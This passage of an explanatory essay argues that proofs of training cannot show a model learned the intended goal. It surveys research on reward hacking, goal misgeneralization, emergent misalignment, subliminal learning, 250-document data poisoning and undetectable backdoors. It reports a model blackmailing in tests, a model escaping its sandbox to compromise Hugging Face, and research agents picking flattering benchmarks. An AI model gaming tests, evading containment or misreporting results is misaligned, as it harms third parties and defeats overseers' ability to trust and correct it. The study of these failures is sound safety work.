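Even this property is slightly incomplete, since a program that copied every file unchanged would satisfy it. A separate test has to measure whether the files get smaller. *GenDB-V* (2026) shows what can happen when a proof leaves out an aim. It generates verified database code specialised for one dataset to make it faster, but the proof doesn't cover speed. Its initial version accepted every valid database. On held-out databases it ran faster than DuckDB, a general-purpose system, in 71 to 84 percent of runs, but on a set of "attack" databases it did so in only 10 percent.

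### Code that passes its tests

The database example is one striking case, so it doesn't show how often a good score is misleading. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with a reviewer's judgement of the same code.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude's code passed the developers' tests 38 percent of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes.

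The headline makes this sound worse than it was, because 11 of those 15 submissions had failed the tests anyway. Only the four that passed help show whether passing tests is a good proxy for being mergeable. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average. Four is a very small sample. If half of all test-passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable ones about 6 percent of the time.

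METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much better. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that marks solutions by running tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68 percent of the human-written ones.

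Without this baseline, one would blame the models for the reviewers' inconsistency. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. On average, the merge rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24 points below it afterward (standard error 2.7 points). The reviewers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

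Some of the rejected code failed to fix the problem or broke something else, and some was merely badly written. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually get comments and revise. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed. But the study is fairly good evidence that, if a trainer had used those tests as the objective, a proof that every score was correct would have certified many changes that the code's maintainers didn't want.

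In neither study did the agents see the tests that marked them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked at what happens when agents can work towards visible tests. They set 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure is

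Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Nearly every agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tested. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. One agent produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs.

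Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. A program whose features work separately but fail in combination may just have bugs, which would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps. The hidden tests checked only requirements in the written specification, so trying to prove that the program satisfied a formal version of that specification would have caught these failures. Krentsel and colleagues class such failures as an evaluation gap, which verification can close in principle. Verification could not have closed the gap in the key-value store, because the requirement wasn't in the specification.

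### The right reward and the wrong goal

A trainer can also write the right objective and still get a model that pursues something else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the standard example in 2022, using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs to the right past obstacles to collect a coin. The agent received a reward only for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, but often ran past the coin to the end.

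To see why a proof of training can't detect this, simplify the game slightly and suppose that nobody can reach the end of a training level without touching the coin. Let R pay 1 for collecting the coin, and let R′ pay 1 for reaching the end. Then in every training level, whatever the agent does,

R = R′.

If the trainer replaced R with R′ and kept the same seed, the agent would receive the same rewards at the same moments, so every update and the final weights would be the same. The trainer could prove which objective they used, but the model would be identical either way. The two objectives differ only in a level where the coin is somewhere else. Running to the end of such a level earns 0 under R and 1 under R′.

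Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. This remedy depends on someone noticing that "get the coin" and "go right" coincide, which is easy in a game. For a large model trained on many different tasks, nobody has a list of all the goals that would have earned the same rewards. Rohin Shah and colleagues make the general point in the subtitle of their 2022 paper, "Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals".

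Anthropic has since found something similar in language models. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where misbehaviour, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down, would help them reach a goal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did not misbehave. Misbehaviour on three such tests fell from 22 percent to only 15 percent.

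They then regenerated the responses so that the assistant explained the ethical reasons for its choice. This lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those dilemmas.

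A dataset in which the user, rather than the assistant, faces a dilemma worked better. The user asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Three million tokens of this data matched the effect of 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The reasoning in the answers was important. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate on the test rose to 19 percent.

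Kutasov and colleagues' results closely resemble the CoinRun case, although the researchers don't describe them as goal misgeneralization. Every transcript in the first dataset showed the assistant declining to misbehave, and a model would respond the same way to all of them whether it had learned "behave well" or "behave well in this kind of story". The researchers mainly blame the original misbehaviour on gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. They think that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on expectations from its earlier training text, probably including science fiction about AI.

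The run on test-like dilemmas and the run on advice could have had equally valid proofs of training, and only the audits distinguished them. But trainers can influence the result, since their choice of examples changed how far the good behaviour spread. The evidence comes from older models and mostly from one family of tests, and the audit was an older version of Anthropic's own, so the same method may not work for every kind of misbehaviour.

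### When the seed decides

In CoinRun, the training process favoured one wrong goal. In other cases it favours nothing in particular, and the outcome depends on chance. A tiny model is enough to show how. Suppose the model predicts y from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, using the formula

prediction = a·x₁ + b·x₂,

and that in every training example both measurements equal y. Any a and b that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. Gradient descent measures how the error changes with a and with b. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the answer is the same for both, so every update changes a and b by the same amount. The difference a − b therefore keeps its starting value for the whole run.

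If the seed starts the model at a = 0.3 and b = −0.1, the difference a − b is 0.4, and training ends at a = 0.7 and b = 0.3. If it starts at a = −0.5 and b = 0.3, the difference is −0.8, and training ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Both models are perfect on the training data and on any new data where the measurements agree. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, however, the first predicts 0.7 and the second predicts 0.1, and the objective does not determine which is better.

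Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification in 2020. In one example, they trained image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated or low-contrast images. A year earlier, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary held-out examples. But accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

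The seed is part of the specification, so a proof of training would cover it. A customer who received the copy that scored 0 could verify that it came from the declared data, code and seed. The proof would not reveal that another seed would have given a much better model, because the other 99 runs are not part of the claim. Training several copies and checking where they disagree would reveal this, but it is expensive for a large model and misses mistakes that all the copies share.

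Reward models have the same problem, which matters more because they supply the objective for other models. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different scores once another model was being trained against them. Such training produces answers unlike those the reward models learned from, and people's recorded preferences were consistent with more than one way of scoring them. Krentsel and colleagues similarly argue that any system that learns to predict what people will approve of can match every recorded judgement and still get the next one wrong.

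### A verified score from a reward model

Cryptographers can now prove that a given reward model produced a given score. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical marketplace where workers submit answers, one company scores them with a private reward model, and another pays the workers according to the scores. The scoring company could save money by substituting a smaller model, or it could report one answer's score as another's. The score alone could not settle a dispute over whether the company had done either.

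In Liao and colleagues' system, the company commits to the reward model's weights in advance and returns each score with a proof. The proof ties the score to that request, those weights, the numerical settings and the program that checks it. A generic proof shows only that some model computed some number. When Liao and colleagues tested one, it remained valid after each of six kinds of substitution, such as changing which request the score belonged to. Their own checks rejected all six. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, a proof took 50 to 206 seconds to produce and 2 to 5 seconds to check.

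As with most proofs of training, the computation uses integers in place of the original arithmetic. The integer version ranked pairs of answers the same way as the original 93.5 to 99 percent of the time. The proof also doesn't cover the first step, in which the program turns the text into numbers. Better engineering could probably fix both problems.

Better engineering would not show whether the reward model is a good judge. Liao and colleagues say they do not claim to prove that it is "well trained, unbiased, or aligned". If it gives longer answers higher scores, whether or not the extra text is useful, workers who pad their answers will earn more, and every payment will have a valid proof. If a developer trains a chatbot with the same reward model, the chatbot will learn to pad its answers too. Verified scores would let the developer rule out a dishonest scoring company as the cause, but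 they would not stop the padding.

### Revising the objective

One reply is that people don't have to get the objective right the first time, because they can release a system, see what goes wrong, rewrite the objective and train again. Krentsel and colleagues recommend this. For the key-value store, they would add the missing requirement, make the test values unpredictable, and possibly add a monitor that compares what the store returns with what users saved. They would then release the new version to a small group first.

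This is a good reply, and much ordinary engineering works this way. People often can't say what they want until they see something they don't want. In an example from Krentsel and colleagues, a company doesn't realise that large refunds need a person's approval until an AI agent has paid out its first four-figure one. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) divides the work similarly. It uses verification to show that a program meets its specification, has people approve the specification, and uses evidence from actual use to correct assumptions about the operating conditions.

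Revision depends on failures that someone can see. The first customer who tried to retrieve one of the missing database values would have noticed the problem. A model that misleads people is harder to catch, because the people it misleads don't complain, and the human judges whose ratings trained the reward model may have made the same mistake. Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help much if they all work from the same incomplete requirements.

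Someone also has to notice the failure before it causes harm. In July 2026, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test went looking for the answers. It broke out of its isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the task rewarded the model for obtaining solutions but did not state that it had to work them out inside the test environment. Evaluators can now add that rule and check the isolation before each test, but they learned of the need only after the model had compromised another company's systems.

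A careless revision can also hide the failure it was meant to fix, as the work by Kutasov and colleagues illustrates. If developers respond to blackmail in a test by training on similar tests, the blackmail disappears from their results, while the model may remain as untrustworthy elsewhere. The audits in that study were informative because they tested situations that the training had not covered. A developer who wants to keep learning from failures has to reserve some tests and never train on them. Proofs of training let an outsider check which data went into the run and confirm, without relying on the developer's word, that it didn't include at least verbatim copies of the reserved tests.

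## When the declared data are used exactly but teach the wrong thing

An outsider who has confirmed that a training run used only the declared data, in the declared order, may still be unable to tell from reading the data what the model learned. Experiments since 2025 have shown several ways this can happen. In each, the researchers ran the training themselves and knew exactly what went in, so they would have learned nothing new from a proof of training.

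### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. The training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

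The researchers found no broad misbehaviour in their main control, a model fine-tuned on secure code. They also found none in a second control, fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. A scanner that looked only for vulnerabilities would flag both insecure datasets, though their effects differed. The size of the effect depends on the questions. The model trained on insecure code without the educational request gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

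Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried twelve open models, fine-tuning each on secure and on insecure code with two seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed.

They also found that misalignment appeared late. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task after 8 of 40 updates and was still no worse on their test than the version trained on secure code. They conclude that developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training early, though in two of the seven affected runs this meant giving up 13 and 25 percent of the task. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four large model families it tested, so the low count among open models may be mostly due to their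 size.

Stopping early depends on detecting the misbehaviour, which can be hard. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent when a system prompt asked it to write its answers as a Python string, and still 22.3 percent with that prompt when only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code.

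In another of their datasets, a fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were normal. The model trained on it answered general questions properly, but when "I feel bored on a road trip" was changed to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. The educational dataset was also less safe than the original study suggested, because GPT-4.1 trained on it misbehaved when a question resembled the training prompts.

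### A preference for cats in a list of numbers

Someone who read Betley and colleagues' dataset carefully would have found the bad code, but careful reading would reveal nothing in the data used for subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues also reported in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" This worked with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and Qwen2.5-7B.

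A proof of the student's training would show that the numbers, the starting weights and every update were exactly as declared. The instruction about cats was part of the earlier computation that produced the numbers, and the student's specification needn't mention it.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when both had the same starting model, and they had a theoretical reason to expect this. The teacher is the starting model plus a small change to its weights. Under suitable conditions, a student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, moves in roughly the direction of that change, and so picks up other traits that came with it.

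Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained students on numbers from biased teachers, and control students on numbers from unbiased models. They counted how often a student's probability of naming the teacher's animal exceeded every control's. Most of their models had only 160 million parameters.

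| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Such runs occur far more often than they would by chance, so some transfer between different models is real, but it is usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger models from two families. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats chose cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before training.

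Tang and colleagues also partly located the signal. They kept how often each number appeared in the teacher's output and made everything else about the sequences independent of the teacher. In the small Pythia models, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer survived, but in OLMo models with a billion parameters, only 5 to 36 percent did. Someone with an unbiased model for comparison could perhaps detect unusual frequencies, but reading the lists wouldn't reveal them.

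### How few documents it takes

In the experiments described so far, the troublesome data made up all or much of the training set. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked how much poisoned data an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered a fixed number of poisoned documents through each training set. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish.

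Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every model size tested, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Most people had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. A hundred documents were too few at any size. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally. In separate experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

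Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where an attacker can put documents. A developer who unknowingly collected poisoned documents would declare them along with everything else, and a proof would show that the run had used them as declared. Reading a sample of the data wouldn't help much. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would hold roughly 155 million documents, and a reader who picked 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. They would need to read about 430,000 to have an even chance, and they would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

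### Data that are harmless until mixed

Testing each data source separately does not reliably solve this problem. The test is to fine-tune a small model on the source and admit the source if nothing goes wrong, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where this gives the wrong answer.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to speak only German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered 72 percent of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's, although either dataset would have passed a test on its own.

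The longer training does not explain this, because the same number of updates on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. Twenty times as many of Michael's lists, with nothing added, produced at most 4 percent. The effect vanished when Clarke and colleagues removed all the names. It also vanished when they replaced the added lists with general instructions, so the added data had to resemble the original data.

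Their explanation is close to the underspecified model in the previous section. Suppose the student's tendency to absorb the German trait is

t·(the prompt is a number task) + m·(the prompt mentions Michael).

In Michael's lists both features are always present, so the data fix only the sum t + m. Training makes the smallest change to the weights that fits the data, and because the task is a much larger part of the prompt than the name, nearly all of the sum goes to t. An ordinary question from Michael isn't a number task, so the trait doesn't appear. The added lists are number tasks without the trait, so they push t towards 0, and m must grow to keep the sum the same.

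In the full version, the fraction of the trait that appears is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)),

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists giving credit to the task and to the name. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3 percent for the 5,000 lists alone and 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching ones. It fits less well elsewhere. It can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 of Michael's lists with nothing added.

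The effect also occurs outside languages and subliminal learning. Developers sometimes train a model on examples of bad behaviour under a prompt that asks for it, hoping that the model won't then behave that way unasked. Clarke and colleagues did this to Qwen3-8B with examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4.3 percent of the time before training and 6.7 percent after training on those examples alone. When the model's own ordinary answers replaced four-fifths of the examples, the rate rose to 15.7 percent under that prompt but stayed at 4.5 percent under a normal one.

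These experiments used small models and artificial datasets, and clean data often reduce bad effects, as people expect. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which drawing a quarter of the training data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal learning. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed emergent misalignment. So adding clean data can remove a bad effect, hide it behind a trigger, leave it unchanged or bring it out, and nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which.

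Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model.

### Honest data and dishonest randomness

A trainer can also leave the data alone and tamper with the random choices in training. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. If the company plants a backdoor, it can sell applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the bank always approves them.

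They prove that for some learning methods, the company can run the prescribed algorithm faithfully on clean data and still plant such a backdoor, by tampering only with the numbers that are supposed to be random. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can then distinguish the model from an honestly trained one, even with the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model, and it is not known whether it extends to the methods behind today's large models. In the notation used earlier, M = C(R, D, s) still holds, but the company has chosen s dishonestly.

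Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suggested that the customer could supply the random numbers, several independent parties could generate them together, or the trainer could prove that they came from a proper source. If a public source publishes a random value after the trainer has committed to the code and data, the specification can require s to be that value, and a verifier can check it like any other input. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) uses a seed that trainers can't predict, much as each Bitcoin puzzle depends on the previous block.

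*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) computes the seed from the dataset and a 32-bit number, which the trainer picks so that they can run more than one experiment. The trainer can therefore choose among about 4.3 billion seeds, and changing a comma in the data would give them another 4.3 billion. They still have far less freedom than if they chose every initial weight. Taking the seed from a public value removes this choice, but a trainer could still abandon a run and wait for the next value, so the verifier again has to count abandoned runs.

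The same paper by Goldwasser and colleagues shows how to add a backdoor to any finished model so that a customer who can only query the model can't detect it. A proof of training would rule that out, because the tampering is an extra step outside the declared run. But they point out that such a proof helps only a customer who already knows which algorithm to run and is just renting the computing power. If the bank is also paying for the company's expertise, the company writes the specification.

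### Which hazards a specification can cover

Compromised randomness was undetectable until somebody described the attack, and checking for it is now routine. Other hazards in this section can also become checkable, at least partly, once they are known. An auditor who knows of a particular poisoned document can demand a proof that the committed data don't contain it. An auditor worried about subliminal learning can require the trainer to declare and prove which model wrote each synthetic example and with which instructions. Such a proof is possible because generating text is itself a computation. The instruction about cats would then be on record. If the teacher's preference came from its own training, however, the record would only identify the teacher, and someone would still have to discover the preference.

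Nobody can yet produce a short certificate that training on a given dataset won't make a model misbehave. A trainer can prove a model's score on a fixed test, but Dubiński and colleagues' diluted models would pass the standard test. Predicting the effect before training works only partly. For one dataset with a hidden preference for pandas, the method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would show the preference 23 percent of the time, but after training it showed it 63 percent of the time. Searching for keywords or related meanings did much worse, detecting no risk. For now, the way to find out what a dataset does to a model is to train the model and examine it, with no guarantee that the examination will test for the right behavior.

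### What an exact record is good for

When someone notices a problem, an exact record of the training makes the cause much easier to find. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why its models kept mentioning goblins. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Two-thirds of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses. OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. The mentions had spread to responses without that personality, and from there into text that OpenAI used to train later models.

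OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too. The records could be used to explain the goblins only after people had tired of them. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a similar search, in which AI agents and their human supervisors traced three odd patterns in a model's answers through six data pipelines, with more than 30 processing stages, to three separate defects.

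A record also lets a developer remove the suspect data and retrain. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing all the data labelled as coming from the financial advice source reduced that rate to zero. Removing a random half of the data reduced it only to 13.9 percent. An AI judge that read each example did as well as the labels here, but it would presumably have done worse on lists of numbers.

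Removing training examples often fails to stop a behaviour that doesn't come from one bad source. Rosser and Lee tried to stop a version of the open model OLMo 3 from telling people that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2 percent of its fine-tuning examples contained anything like that phrase, yet removing the 10 percent of examples that seemed most responsible made no difference. They tried the same with other habits, such as presenting both sides of a question, and mostly failed. They suspect that the model had learned most of those habits before fine-tuning, as part of a general idea of how assistants talk. Fine-tuning does seem to have taught the remark about feelings, but removal still didn't work. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that flattery survived the removal of 60,000 examples.

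Knowing which model wrote the training data can help when deleting examples doesn't fix a problem. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts, and it inherited a habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from models outside the Gemini family largely removed the habit. To try that repair, a developer would need a record of which model wrote each answer.

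Outsiders can also do this work if they have the data. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind Olmo, publishes its training data, intermediate models and recipes. The company Goodfire used them to find out why one stage of training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, and traced part of the change to individual examples in which the "preferred" answer was the compliant one. Its method also showed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change few people would think to test for.

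Because Ai2 publishes everything, a sceptic with enough computing power can repeat the training and see whether the published data produce the published model. A company that keeps its data private could let an auditor inspect them in confidence, but the auditor couldn't check them this way. A proof of training would show the auditor that the company had used those files.

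## Why certifying a run does not show that the design was a good choice

People who publish a training recipe usually claim that it is better than the alternatives. A proof of training can't establish this, because it concerns one run that took place. Write S(r, s) for the benchmark score of a model trained with recipe r and seed s. In the example of the AI agent's honesty recipe, the proofs establish that

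S(r, s) = 91

for one recipe and one seed. The claim that r is better than a rival recipe r′ is

average of S(r, s) over all seeds > average of S(r′, s) over all seeds.

Nearly all the scores in this comparison would come from runs that nobody has done. Anyone who adopts the recipe will also use it with other data, larger models and new kinds of users, so the claim they care about covers runs that are not yet possible.

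### The best of twenty equal recipes

Suppose the agent tried twenty equally good recipes. Each recipe's score is normally distributed across seeds, with a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 3 points. The agent runs each recipe once and reports only the best result, with a valid proof.

A single run scores below 85 + 3z with probability Φ(z), the normal distribution function, so all twenty do with probability Φ(z)²⁰. This equals one half when z is about 1.82, so there is an even chance that the best run scores at least 90.5. The average is slightly higher:

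E[best score] = 85 + 3 × 1.87 ≈ 90.6,

where 1.87 is the expected largest value among twenty draws from a standard normal distribution. The report therefore overstates the recipe's merit by 5.6 points on average, and with other seeds a different recipe would probably have won. A significance test on the winning run alone wouldn't help much. At the usual 5 percent level, at least one of twenty equal recipes will seem better than 85 in 64 percent of cases. With a hundred recipes, the expected inflation rises to 7.5 points.

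The remedy is for the agent to publish a commitment to all twenty specifications before training. Afterwards, it must supply a proven score for each or admit that the run failed. The winner still scores about 90.6, but readers can see that the scores cluster around 85 and that the top score is about what luck alone would produce. If the recipes did differ, readers could estimate by how much. For example, if their true merits also had a standard deviation of 3, the best score would be about 92.9 on average, and half of its lead over 85 would reflect true merit. A simpler check is to rerun the winner with a new seed. If the recipes are equal, its expected score falls back to 85.

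The agent could still test hundreds of recipes in private and put only the twenty best on the list. This does little harm if the seeds come from a public random value released after the commitment, because luck in the private runs doesn't carry over to new seeds. But a recipe that happened to suit the benchmark's questions will suit them again, so the final test needs new questions too.

Something close to this happened on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would still be expected to be two standard deviations above the true level. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every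 score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Several of them work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, but that doesn't affect the argument about selection.

They also found that increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training set from 0 to 70 percent raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. This gain is not luck, so reruns would not remove it, but it may be weak evidence of how good the model is elsewhere.

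### What the score measures

Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for mentions of benchmarks and language models, and used a language model to screen the 2,189 matches. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

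Most of the papers (78 percent) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Just over half gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16 percent used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell a three-point lead from noise. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Many used whatever questions were available, which can skew the results. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

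These percentages are rough. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The figure for statistical tests is probably one of the more reliable ones, since a reviewer only has to check whether the paper reports any.

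Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as their worked example. They consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics but are less sure that it is a valid test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models have done markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. Even if a proof of training ruled out verbatim copies of the questions, it wouldn't show whether a high score came from reasoning.

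Someone would have to check whether the honesty benchmark's scores correlate with scores on other honesty tests or mostly with scores on tests of factual knowledge.

### When AI agents choose the experiments

An AI system that does its own research makes all these choices itself. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine-learning projects from the idea to the finished paper. They invented a task, in which a model must classify strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system would have seen it before.

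To test the choice of benchmark, they asked each system to pick four of twenty datasets, with the best known score on each as the only clue to its difficulty. To test for data leakage, they flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so a model that hadn't seen the test data should score at most about 80 or 70 percent. To test for misuse of metrics, they supplied two equally reasonable measures and corrupted the labels so that results looked worse on one of them.

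The last fault was selection after the fact. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between models and keep the test data for a final evaluation. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments to choose from, then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that chose properly would have picked the same experiment before and after the reversal.

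| Fault | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 | Detection accuracy: paper alone | With logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | Picked the first four listed in 82.4% of selections | Made 47.1% of its picks from the easiest fifth, against 18.0% with the best known scores hidden | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | None in 20 runs, but 2 used partial or invented data | None in 20 runs, but 5 used partial or invented data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
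| Misuse of metrics | No sign of picking the flattering one; followed the order in the prompt | No sign of picking the flattering one; 16 of 40 runs used neither | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | Chose the experiment with the worst validation results 10% of the time, up from 1% | Chose it 49% of the time, up from 0% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

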